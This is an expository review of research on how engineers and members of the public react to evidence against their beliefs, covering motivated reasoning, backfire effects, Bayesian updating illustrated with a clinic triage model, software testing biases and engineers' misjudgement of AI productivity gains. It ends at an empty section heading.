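# How engineers respond to safety information that challenges their confidence in their own AI systems

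## What counts as safety information and as resistance to it

Safety information is any evidence or argument that an AI system may fail or cause harm. People who build AI systems regularly encounter such information about their own systems, through failed tests, audits, incidents at other companies, training courses and essays about where the technology is heading. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have studied reactions to unwelcome evidence for decades, mostly with members of the public and mostly on political questions. Research on engineers is newer, and there is much less of it.

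Suppose an engineer has built a model that sorts patients' messages to a clinic by urgency. She is 95% sure it is safe, meaning it misses fewer urgent messages than the nurses who sort them now. A colleague then runs a safety test and reports to her that the model failed because it filed too many descriptions of stroke symptoms under "routine".

She might accept the result, hold back the release and retrain the model. She might accept it and do nothing because her manager will not move the launch date. She might dispute the test, arguing that whoever wrote the messages mislabelled half of them. She might accept that the test is sound but call it irrelevant because the clinic's patients do not write like the test messages. Or she might become more confident than before because she looked for flaws in the report and found many.

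These reactions differ in whether the engineer changes her belief, meaning how likely she thinks it is that the model is safe, and whether she changes her practice, for example by delaying a release or adding a check. The engineer who accepts the result and launches anyway has changed only her belief. Practice can also change without belief. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, followed teams at a technology organisation with a responsible-AI process, the checklists, templates, reviews and training used to get staff to look for harms. One team filled in its templates after the fact, solely to show clients that it had complied. A developer said she would use the templates only if the organisation made them mandatory. Staff like her are non-champions, practitioners with neither a formal role in responsible AI nor a prior motivation to promote it, and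 a completed form is poor evidence of what they believe.

What people say they believe is a third thing. Druckman and McGrath (2018) point out in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* that survey respondents sometimes answer to show loyalty or to stay consistent with an earlier answer. An engineer who tells a launch meeting that she still trusts her model may privately have become much less sure.

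### Resistance, backfire, motivated reasoning and calibration

The failed test is counter-attitudinal information, since it points against what the engineer already believes. If she changes little or not at all after reading it, that outcome is called resistance, whether or not she has a good reason. A stronger outcome is a backfire effect, in which evidence against a belief makes a person hold it more firmly.

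Motivated reasoning means judging evidence more or less strictly according to whether its conclusion is welcome. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Kunda argued that people with directional goals reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would seem reasonable to a neutral observer, and that they do not notice how wanting it has biased their search for reasons. Engineers can find such reasons unusually easily, because every test has limits and the person who built the system often knows them best.

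Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. If engineers are 95% sure that each of a hundred systems is safe, and about ninety-five prove safe, they are well calibrated. The same idea applies to ranges. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) uses 50% confidence intervals, which are ranges that a person thinks have an even chance of containing the true answer. A well-calibrated person's intervals contain it half of the time. One report cannot show that an engineer is miscalibrated, because calibration is measured over many judgements. But her calibration does affect whether her resistance to the report is dangerous. If her confidence is justified, at least some of it should survive a single bad result.

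### How far a bad test result should move someone

Bayes' rule gives a benchmark for how far. It is easiest to use with odds: 95% sure means odds of 19 to 1 that the model is safe. The rule is

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence if the model is safe, divided by the probability of seeing it if the model is unsafe. Say the test fails 80% of unsafe models and 20% of safe ones. A failure is then four times likelier from an unsafe model, so the odds of safety fall by a factor of four: 19 × 0.20/0.80 = 4.75. Odds of 4.75 to 1 correspond to about 83%.

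When a failed safety test lowers confidence in the model's safety from 95% to 83%, the chance that the model is unsafe more than triples, from 5% to 17%, though the drop may look mild. Few clinics would knowingly accept a one-in-six chance that the model misses more emergencies than their nurses do. Practice may therefore have to change long before people believe the model is probably unsafe.

Suppose a second engineer is equally sure at the start but thinks the test is far too harsh. He believes it fails 80% of unsafe models but also 64% of safe ones. A failure is then only 1.25 times as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one, so his odds that the model is safe fall to 15.2 to 1, or about 94%. The two engineers disagree only about the share of safe models that the test fails, which anyone with access to some models of proven safety could measure.

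The table gives some other cases. "Weight" is how many times likelier the engineer thinks a failed test is if the model is unsafe.

| Engineer | Sure before | Weight | Odds after | Sure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the test | 95% | 4 | 4.75 to 1 | 83% |
| Thinks the test too harsh | 95% | 1.25 | 15.2 to 1 | 94% |
| Had already taken this result into account | 95% | 1 | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| Accepts the test, nearly certain at the start | 99% | 4 | 24.75 to 1 | 96% |
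| Accepts the test, undecided at the start | 50% | 4 | 0.25 to 1 | 20% |
| Backfires | 95% | 0.8 | 23.75 to 1 | 96% |

Backfire means ending up more confident than before, which in the running example means above 95%. This happens when the engineer gives the report a weight below 1, treating a failed safety test as evidence in the model's favour. An engineer who backfires could go from 95% to 96%, but the engineer who started at 99% also finishes at 96% after giving the report its full weight. Final confidence alone is therefore almost no guide to how someone handled the evidence.

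### Why a small shift is weak evidence of bias

An engineer who barely changes her mind may be protecting her work, but the table gives three innocent explanations: a strong prior belief, doubts about the test, and earlier knowledge of the result. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, gives an example of how such explanations can combine to mislead an observer. Three imaginary Democrats and three imaginary Republicans read a study on whether humans are the main cause of climate change. All six agree that the study is worth a likelihood ratio of 3, but two of the Republicans read it some time ago and have already adjusted their views, so they don't adjust them again. The Democrats' average belief rises from about 64% to 81%, while the Republicans' average stays near 26%. An observer would see the two groups move further apart after reading the same study,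 although nobody in the example has reasoned badly.

According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 89 people who answered questionnaires both before and after a public event on AI risk at Harvard University raised their estimates of existential risk from AI by 6 percentage points on average. Those with little prior familiarity with the subject changed their estimates most, although both groups had started from similar estimates. It is at least as likely that the better-informed attendees had already heard the arguments as that they had closed their minds to them.

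Thaler's version of Bayes' rule shows exactly where the ambiguity comes from. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, and Thaler then adds a term for motive:

log odds after = log odds before + log likelihood ratio + φ × (pull of the preferred answer)

The symbol φ stands for how susceptible the person is to that pull. At φ = 0 the formula is plain Bayes' rule. In the clinic model, an engineer who privately gives the test its full weight of 4, but whose wish to launch multiplies the odds of safety by 3.2, ends at 19 ÷ 4 × 3.2 = 15.2 to 1. This is the same figure that the engineer with honest doubts about the test reached. If the wish multiplies the odds by more than 4, the engineer ends up more confident than before the test, which is backfire.

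Motivated and justified scepticism can look the same to an observer. Druckman and McGrath call this an observational equivalence problem and extend it even to backfire, where people move away from the position a message supports. A listener who believes that a speaker is well informed but has opposed interests may sensibly do the opposite of what the speaker advises. An engineer could reason this way if she suspects that a rival team is failing her model to win the model's budget. She might be wrong about the rival team without engaging in wishful thinking.

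Motivated reasoning has long been hard to distinguish from reasoning based on prior beliefs. Kunda recounts how critics in the 1970s reinterpreted all the research on motivated reasoning as the effect of prior beliefs and expectations. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) applies the same distinction to software that analyses evidence, and notes that a Bayesian with a strong prior and a motivated reasoner can reach the same conclusion. In the model in *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026), two Bayesians who are each 96% sure of different answers can move further apart as they receive the same evidence. The paper concludes that confirmation bias of this type cannot count as irrational. The model does show that this pattern can arise without bias, but it cannot show whether the people in a given experiment were unbiased.

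A strong prior can also excuse someone for only so long. Three independent failed tests, each with a weight of 4, should bring the first engineer from 95% down to about 23%. The one who thinks the tests too harsh would still be at 91%, but his confidence would also have fallen. Kahan notes in a shorter essay that a person who sets the weight of new evidence entirely by what they already believe will never change their mind, however much valid evidence arrives. This is pure confirmation bias, which Kahan distinguishes from motivated reasoning, where the weight depends on some goal other than truth. An engineer with confirmation bias discounts the report because she believes the model works, while a motivated engineer discounts it because she needs the model to work. If the motivated engineer's manager promised that a delay would not harm her, her opinion of the test should improve.

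### What would reveal motivated reasoning

One can judge the engineer's objection by asking whether she would still have questioned who labelled the messages if the model had passed the same test. If she objects only when the model fails, her standard of proof depends on the result. If she had complained about the labels beforehand, or would have complained after a pass as well, her scepticism may be justified. An experimenter can make this comparison with strangers by giving everyone the same description of a study and varying only the result, as Lord, Ross and Lepper did in 1979 and as Clark (2026), in *Morally offensive scientific findings*, did with scientific abstracts.

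Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, object that switching the result changes more than whether the reader likes it. It can also change how surprising the result is, and surprise is a fair reason to check the method. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that someone set up the test wrongly, so that it passes or fails models at random, and a 90% chance that it works as described above. With her 95% prior, Bayes' rule raises her suspicion of a faulty test to about 19% after a failure and lowers it to about 7% after a pass. She judges the same method more harshly when the news is bad, even though her wishes played no part in the calculation. A difference in strictness is evidence of motive only to the extent that it exceeds what her prior would produce.

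Thaler's design is one way round this. A person first names a figure that they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. The engineer might name 2% as the share of urgent messages that her model misses. She then receives a message that the true figure is higher, or that it is lower, from a source that is either always right or always wrong, and she has to guess which kind of source it is. By her own account both messages were equally likely, so neither should affect her trust in the source. If she trusts "lower" more than "higher", her preference for a lower figure is affecting her judgement.

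Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, relied on the order of information instead. A Bayesian who ends up with the same information should hold the same belief, whatever order it came in. The participants judged US ballot propositions. When they only had to evaluate a proposition, learning early which party backed it made no detectable difference. When they had to argue an assigned side, the timing of the assignment mattered. If they learned their side after reading the information, those told to argue in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than those told to argue against. If they knew their side beforehand, the difference was nearly 12%. The study didn't involve engineers, but an engineer who knows she must defend her model at a launch review reads the test report with her side already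 assigned, so her situation looks much more like that of the participants who knew their side beforehand.

### The evidence on engineers

Experiments with the public can isolate the effect of motive, but the participants are not judging systems they built. Experiments with engineers can show whether training or a reminder changes their work, though that work is often an exercise set by the researchers. Surveys record opinions. Workplace observation records what people say and do, but without a comparison group. Accounts of real failures cover high-stakes events, but they are written with hindsight.

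Few researchers have run the study in the clinic example, giving engineers adverse evidence about a system they built and then measuring both belief and practice. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured changes in belief by having 111 AI experts, most of them academics, rate nine statements about AI risk before and after reading a randomly assigned text. The texts did not concern the experts' own systems, and Field did not track what the experts did afterwards. Nahar and colleagues showed 29 practitioners stories of harm that their own systems might cause, and measured how long the practitioners spent looking for harms and how many kinds they found. But a language model had written the stories, and a story about what might go wrong is easier to dismiss than a test that the system has already failed.

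## What experiments with the public show about motivated reasoning and backfire

Psychologists and political scientists have tested reactions to unwelcome evidence mostly on students and online volunteers, using material about coffee, capital punishment and the Iraq war. None of the participants had built what they were judging. The advantage of these experiments is that researchers can decide who sees which evidence and compare people who have a stake in the answer with people who don't.

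### How a wish enters the reasoning

Kunda argues that people fail to notice their own motivated reasoning because their wishes influence which memories they retrieve and which rules of inference they apply, and the memories may be true and the rules sound. In one experiment that Kunda reviewed, people estimated the chance that a car in a hit-and-run accident was green, given a witness's report and the share of cars that were green. People usually ignore that share, but those who answered as if they were the green-car company's lawyer took it into account and gave much lower estimates when green cars were rare. They may have used the right method because it helped their client, although Kunda allows that they may simply have thought harder.

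Kunda's own experiments used an article claiming that caffeine endangers women's health. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Prior beliefs could explain this gap, since heavy consumers may already have thought caffeine harmless. But men presumably held the same beliefs, and among men consumption made no difference. Among women, the gap appeared only when the article described the risks as serious. The resistance came from readers with a personal stake in the claim being false, which makes this better evidence of motive than most of the research that followed.

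Sherman and Kunda found limits to this resistance in a later experiment. Readers of a caffeine study that threatened their own habits rated its methods as less sound than other readers did, but they still rated its strong features above its weak ones.

Another experiment in Kunda's review more closely resembles a failed safety test. Researchers gave students a laboratory test for a fictitious enzyme deficiency and told some of them they had it. Those students rated the test as less accurate and the deficiency as less serious than students with a clean result did. Wishful thinking would explain this, but so would surprise, since students ordinarily believe they are healthier than average.

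Kunda also reviewed experiments on what makes people more careful. People who expected to justify their judgements to others were less swayed by first impressions and less overconfident, but only if they expected this before they saw the information. The expectation also did not help people who lacked a better method.

### The capital punishment experiment

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the most famous experiment in this field. From a survey of 151 Stanford undergraduates, the researchers picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of capital punishment. Each student read two invented studies, one showing that capital punishment deters murder and the other showing that it doesn't. One of the studies followed murder rates over time, and the other compared neighbouring states. The researchers varied which method went with which result,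 so a preference for one method could not explain the students' ratings of the studies.

The students first read a short summary of a study's result and said how much it had changed their views. They then read about the study's methods and criticisms of it, rated its quality, and reported again how much their views had changed. Guess and Coppock (2020) report the original figures in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, and some of them appear below. All the scales ran from −8 to 8, and a positive change means more support for capital punishment.

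| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Quality of the study finding none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Change after the bare result: deterrence | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Change after the bare result: no deterrence | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Change after details and criticisms: deterrence | 0.8 | −0.9 |
| Change after details and criticisms: no deterrence | 0.7 | −0.8 |

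Each side thought the study that agreed with it was the better one, which Lord, Ross and Lepper called biased assimilation. Both sides also reported that their views had become more extreme by the end, which the researchers called attitude polarisation.

The middle rows show that when the students had seen only the bare result, both groups moved towards it, even when it was unwelcome. They turned against the unwelcome study once they had read its details and the criticisms. This fits Kunda's account, because the students rejected the unwelcome conclusion only once the experimenters had given them respectable reasons to.

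One objection to the experiment is that the students estimated their own change in attitude. People judge such changes poorly, and someone who feels indignant at a bad study may report that their opinion has hardened when it hasn't changed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies and again found substantial biased assimilation, with polarisation in self-reported changes. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared attitudes measured before and after has found polarisation. Some individuals do seem to polarise. Kuhn and Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), called it a real but infrequent outcome of reading mixed evidence.

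A more basic objection is that the experiment had no control group. All 48 students read one study on each side, so nobody could compare them with similar students who had read something else. Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment online with nearly 700 people and randomly varied how many of the two reports found deterrence. The 118 people who read one report on each side closely matched the 1979 pattern. Supporters rated the quality of the study finding deterrence 3.2 points above the other, opponents rated it 2.8 points below, and both sides reported moving further apart.

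The random comparison, by contrast, showed that people's beliefs moved toward whatever evidence they had received. Each report that found no deterrence lowered conservatives' belief in deterrence by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and each report that found deterrence raised liberals' belief by 0.3 points. So people can judge an unwelcome study harshly and still shift toward its conclusion. The clinic engineer who criticizes her colleague's test in a meeting may leave less sure of her model.

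The harsh grading can also be explained without motivated reasoning. Kunda conceded that each student may have found one of the two studies less plausible because of what the student already believed. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found in two experiments that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their prior beliefs, worked harder to refute them and judged them weaker. These results don't establish whether people were influenced by what they wanted to be true or by what they expected to be true. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argued that even polarisation is consistent with an unbiased reading of the evidence. The 1979 experiment is good evidence that people judge a study partly by its conclusion. It is much weaker evidence of motive than the caffeine experiments are, and even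 weaker evidence that facts push people's views further apart.

### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

*When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) popularized the idea that corrections can strengthen a false belief. In four experiments, people read mock news articles containing a politician's misleading claim, some of which also included a correction. The corrections often failed to reduce the false belief in the group most inclined to hold it, and in several cases they increased it. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect.

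The best-known case concerned Iraq's weapons before the American invasion of 2003. In *Corrections research in Washington Post*, Nyhan quotes the newspaper's account of the figures. Among conservatives who read only the Bush administration's claims, 34% thought Iraq had hidden or destroyed its weapons before the invasion. Among those who also read a refutation, drawn from the official report that found no such weapons, 64% thought Iraq really did have them.

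Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for backfire on a much larger scale. Poynter (2016) described an early version, in which they showed 8,100 people corrections of politicians' claims on 36 topics. They found backfire only on the Iraqi weapons, and it disappeared when they worded the correction more simply. By the time they published in 2019, they had run five experiments with more than 10,000 people and 52 topics, and concluded that none of the corrections reliably caused backfire. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) gives the results by ideology. Corrections moved liberals significantly towards the facts on 85% of the issues, moderates on 96% and conservatives on 83%. On the remaining issues people showed no clear response, which may be resistance to the corrections but is not backfire.

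Guess and Coppock looked for backfire in two further experiments. In one, they showed about 1,200 people videos for and against raising the US minimum wage. A video against the increase lowered Democrats' preferred minimum wage by about $1.38 an hour, and a video in favour raised Republicans' by about 80 cents. In the other, about 2,100 people read about research that found evidence either for or against gun laws. The effects were small and mostly indistinguishable from zero. The only hint of backlash came from people who said that gun control mattered little to them, whereas the theory predicts backlash among people who care a lot. It also disappeared after Guess and Coppock adjusted for the number of comparisons.

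A researcher who checks ten separate subgroups at the usual 5% threshold has about a 40% chance of finding at least one effect that isn't there. In a 2020 methodological review, Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer noted that researchers had found backfire on matters of political outlook only within subgroups, and that the subgroups differed from one study to the next. They called for larger samples and more reliable questions, since answers to a badly worded question vary on their own and some of that variation will look like backfire.

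Nyhan came to agree, arguing in *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions* (2021) that corrections usually do make people's beliefs more accurate, but that the gains fade or are undone by new cues from politicians and the media. Backfire is therefore not needed to explain why false beliefs survive for years after journalists and researchers have debunked them. Nyhan thinks that making corrections more effective and cutting off the supply of false claims from people the audience trusts matter more than preventing backfire.

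Taken together, these replications show that people usually move modestly towards the evidence, though the effect often wears off, and that the most committed people tend to move least. The fear of making an engineer more confident in her system is therefore a poor reason not to tell her about a failed test. She is more likely to take the result seriously at first and stop thinking about it within a couple of months.

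### Whether skill with numbers makes it worse

Kahan has long argued that technical training does not protect people from motivated reasoning. In an interview in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, he says that goals can steer slow, careful analysis as well as gut reactions, and that even expert scientists sometimes bend their evaluations towards the results they want.

The best-known test of this idea is a study of "motivated numeracy" that Kahan and three colleagues published in 2017. They gave Americans a small table of results in which the raw counts suggested the wrong answer and comparing proportions gave the right one. When the table described a skin cream, people with better numerical skills were more often right. When similar numbers described a gun-control law, the skilled did much better if the right answer suited their politics, so skilled liberals and conservatives disagreed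 more than unskilled ones did. The proposed explanation is that everyone accepts a first impression they like, but only people who are good with numbers can find the flaw in one they dislike.

Replications do not strongly support the idea that numerical skill generally makes motivated reasoning worse, which would be bad news for engineering if it were true. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans, and other attempts have given mixed results. It seems that numerical skill does not reliably remove the bias, and that there is only weak evidence that it makes the bias worse.

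Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, used the same kind of table to study how people read evidence about AI. They ran two experiments with German adults, one with 1,692 people and one with 2,464. In one task, the table reported test drives by two types of car. The first type had completed 223 drives without a dangerous incident and 75 with one, and the second had completed 107 without and 21 with. The second type was more reliable because it had an incident on 16% of its drives, against 25% for the first, even though the first had more safe drives in total. Some participants saw the cars labelled A and B, while others saw the same numbers with the cars labelled conventional and self-driving. Hemesath and Tepe also switched which type was more reliable, and set similar tasks about parking permits and about predicting whether prisoners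 would reoffend.

People's attitudes to AI made a large difference to their answers when they saw the real labels, but none when they saw the neutral ones. In the parking task, people whose attitudes strongly matched the right answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to find it than people who saw neutral labels, and those whose attitudes strongly opposed it were more than 20 points less likely. Results for self-driving cars were similar. In the reoffending task, people were less accurate when the right answer was unwelcome, but no more accurate when it was welcome. Opinions on whether the state should regulate AI mattered much less, except in the reoffending task.

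Motivated reasoning affected people at ease with AI as well as those wary of it. People with few worries about AI were more likely to misread a table in which the human procedure had done better. An engineer is in roughly the same position when she reads a report that nurses outperformed her model.

There are reasons to doubt that these numbers apply to engineers. Each task had two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time, and participants were right only 52% of the time on parking permits, 66% on cars and 61% on reoffending. Many evidently never worked out the proportions, and attitudes have the most influence when people answer without calculating. An engineer who compares error rates for a living would rarely misread this particular table. More educated participants were more accurate overall. Hemesath and Tepe found no substantial sign that education changed the size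 of the bias, though they warn that their sample was too small for a firm answer. They also measured people's attitudes rather than assigning them, so a person who gave the wrong answer may have expected AI to do badly without wanting it to.

### Facts and conspiracy believers

In two experiments with 2,193 American adults, *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested whether conspiracy believers deserve their reputation for being unmoved by evidence. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their reasons. A language model restated the belief in one sentence, and the participant rated that statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The participant then exchanged several messages with an AI system that argued against the theory, and rated the statement again.

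The first experiment, with 1,290 people, changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out which ones mattered.

| What the AI did, or what participants heard about it | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 10.9 points |
| AI informed without trying to persuade | 11.6 points |
| AI kept its answers short | 13.8 points |
| Participants told it was a debate | 11.9 points |
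| Participants told the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| AI tried to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |

Only the last version differed clearly from the standard one. Without facts, the AI used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, which had little effect. Warmth made no detectable difference. The version that only gave information was much less friendly but worked about as well as the standard one.

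The second experiment, with 903 people, added a control group who chatted with the AI about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. Belief fell by 1.4 points in this group, compared with 14.6 after the standard conversation and 11.8 after a single message written to answer the participant's own reasons. Among people in the standard conversation who started above the midpoint, 23% finished below it. Costello and colleagues note that in their earlier work the effect was still there two months later, so it need not fade when the evidence addresses a person's actual reasons.

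People who trusted AI moved more, but those who trusted it little still moved by about 11 points. Having heard counterarguments before made no detectable difference, but participants who had found them weak changed less. This may be a small warning for anyone bringing familiar safety arguments to engineers who have already dismissed them.

The experiments could detect only large differences between versions, so friendliness or a neutral framing may still help a little. The version without facts also lacked sources and precision, so "facts" here covers all three. And people who join online studies may not include the most devoted believers. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that evidence can't change strongly held beliefs. It suggests that many corrections fail because they are generic. A statement in a test report such as "the model missed urgent cases" is generic. A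 report that addresses the engineer's own reasons for thinking the model safe, and shows message by message where each one fails, is much closer to what worked.

### From the public to engineers

The largest difference between these participants and an engineer is that none of them had built the thing the evidence criticised. The heavy coffee drinkers come closest, because the article threatened something they did every day, and they resisted most when the threat was serious. An engineer's reputation and next promotion may depend on a launch, so her motive to resist could well be stronger than theirs, but no experiment described here measures how much stronger.

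The engineer also knows far more than the participants in these experiments did. Her knowledge should help her with a misleading table, but it also gives her more objections to raise, some of them good. In most of the experiments on misperceptions, the researchers already knew the right answer, so they counted movement towards the correction as success. When the clinic runs its test, nobody knows whether the model is safe. The engineer has watched it sort thousands of messages, so her doubts about a new test deserve more weight than a participant's doubts about a report on Iraq.

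None of these experiments measured whether people changed what they did in practice. Guess and Coppock's results hint that this may be harder than changing beliefs. The reports that raised liberals' belief in deterrence by 0.3 points raised their support for capital punishment by only 0.01, so participants accepted some of the factual evidence but kept their view of the policy.

The finding on timing looks the most useful in a workplace, although it comes from people judging essays, personalities and a mock murder trial. Having to justify their judgements made them more careful only if they knew about it in advance. Little and Nunnari's participants, however, became more biased when they knew in advance which side they would have to argue. A clinic could tell the engineer before the test runs that she will have to explain her reading of the result, whichever way it comes out, and decide later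 who will defend the launch.

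## How well engineers judge their own work

Researchers can check an engineer's judgement by comparing her recorded predictions with what happens. They have done versions of this for software testing, statistical models and the time that programming tasks take. Many of the participants did this kind of work for a living, unlike the people in the experiments on coffee and capital punishment. But none of the studies described here asked anyone to judge the safety of a system they had built.

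### Testing software to show that it works

A tester cannot try every possible input, so she has to choose. Suppose a clinic's booking form should accept any age from 0 to 120. A positive test checks that the form works with ordinary input, such as an age of 35. A tester can also enter −4, 700 or "forty", which the form should reject. Positive test bias is the habit of choosing mostly positive tests, and so looking for evidence that the program works rather than for ways to break it.

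Experimenters measure positive test bias by asking people to test a program against its specification, the written description of what it should do, and counting the positive tests and the tests that challenge the program. The review *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (2005) puts the ratio at about four to one. Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues (1994) found the same tendency in two experiments with people of varying expertise, reported in *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective*. In *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994) had testers talk aloud as they worked, and concluded that the specification drives testers' ideas about what to check. For example, a tester has little reason to try a negative age if the specification never mentions negative ages.

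A ratio of four to one does not prove bad judgement. Positive tests also find faults, such as a form wrongly rejecting an age of 70, and they cover the ordinary ages that most patients will enter. The right mix depends on where the faults are, which nobody knows beforehand.

Experience does not reliably reduce confirmation bias. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering*, a 2017 review by Mohanani, Salman and colleagues, reports that programming expertise seemed to have no effect on it, whereas knowledge of the subject matter and the completeness of the specification did. In another study the review covers, experienced people who no longer worked as developers or testers showed less bias than experienced people who still did. Daily work in these jobs may encourage the bias, or less biased people may be more likely to leave them. Participants trained in logical reasoning and hypothesis testing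 also showed less bias. Some of this research measured bias indirectly. In a study from PPIG's *22nd Annual Workshop* (2010), developers and testers did tasks from cognitive psychology, and someone who does badly on those may still test software well.

Bayes' rule shows why a long run of positive tests can leave the clinic engineer too confident. Suppose she tries obvious messages, such as "crushing chest pain", which 99% of safe models and 95% of unsafe ones would sort correctly. Each pass multiplies the odds that her model is safe by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, while a pass on her colleague's test would have multiplied them by 4. She would need about 34 passes on easy messages to raise the odds as much, and more if the messages resemble one another.

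### How strong the research on engineers' biases is

Mohanani and colleagues found 65 studies of cognitive biases in software engineering, published between 1990 and 2016 and covering 37 biases. Twenty-six looked at anchoring (staying too close to the first number or idea one meets), 23 at confirmation bias and 16 at overconfidence. Thirty used experiments. But 21 of the biases appeared in only one or two studies, researchers used the same name for different things, and the team found no replications or meta-analyses. They found proposed remedies for only six biases, none of them properly tested. In *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, Salman, Turhan and colleagues have since reported three replications of an experiment on testers, so the evidence on testing is now somewhat better than the review suggests.

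Only a few of these studies measured confidence directly. In one, software students estimated how much effort tasks would take, and their confidence intervals were far too narrow. They were too optimistic about difficult tasks and too pessimistic about easy ones. In another, people in technical roles gave more optimistic estimates for web development tasks than people in non-technical roles, so knowing more about the work did not make them more realistic.

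A little evidence comes from real workplaces. According to *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025), Chattopadhyay and colleagues watched ten developers at a startup for an hour and found a bias in 70% of the actions they later had to undo, redo or discard. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often biases occurred in the actions that developers kept. Mohanani and colleagues point out that the laboratory experiments can show that a bias exists without showing that it does much harm to real projects.

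### Data scientists and flawed models

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a flawed model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant examined the model with one of two widely used interpretability tools, which chart how much each input influences a model's predictions. Kaur and colleagues had asked six other data scientists what problems they commonly met, and built six of those problems into the exercise.

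| Problem | How it appeared in the exercise | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age changed to 38 for a tenth of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" listed separately | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Education included twice in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours grouped into wide bands | 3 of 11 |
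| Changes over time | A question about using the 1994 model on current data | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | A request to improve the model by looking at 20 of its mistakes | 8 of 11 |

Kaur and colleagues counted a problem as noticed if a participant showed any confusion or suspicion, or wanted more testing. Even by this generous standard, the average participant noticed about 2.5 of the six problems. Ten people doubted that the model would work on current data, but that doubt was prompted by the question they were asked. For the four faults planted in the data, participants noticed something in 11 of 44 possible cases.

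The participants were nevertheless fairly confident. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 on average and the reasonableness of the explanations at 5.0. The false ages produced a spike in predicted income at age 38. One participant accepted it with the words "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Average trust in the tools was 3.70 before the exercise and 3.90 afterwards, a difference too small to mean much with 11 people.

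Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, using the same data and models. Some saw the real charts, while others saw charts on which the researchers had moved the labels so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. The false charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but made no detectable difference to how reasonable they found the explanations or how ready they thought the model was for deployment. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model above the midpoint for readiness. Doubts about a model evidently do not always affect the decision to release it, although participants here only rated readiness in a survey.

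Their confidence was partly justified, since people who felt they understood the charts read them more accurately, with a correlation of 0.49. But no more than 6% could accurately explain what the scores on any of the charts meant. Experience helped more here than in the testing studies. People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model, although experience was only modestly related to confidence in the model.

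### How much time AI tools save

The clearest comparison between engineers' beliefs and a measured outcome comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on the study's open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

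The table converts the results into minutes for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still thought it had cut it by 20%. It had actually increased their time by 19% (confidence interval 2% to 39%). These figures show that the developers' estimates were wrong, but do not show poor calibration because they do not measure how sure the developers were.

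The engineers were wrong about what the AI tool added to their work, but they were much better at judging which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated with actual completion times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't.

Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from the slowdown, because the developers knew their projects unusually well and the projects were large and had high standards. METR (2025) later wrote that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much more robust conclusion than "AI slows down developers".

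### What the 2026 follow-up changed

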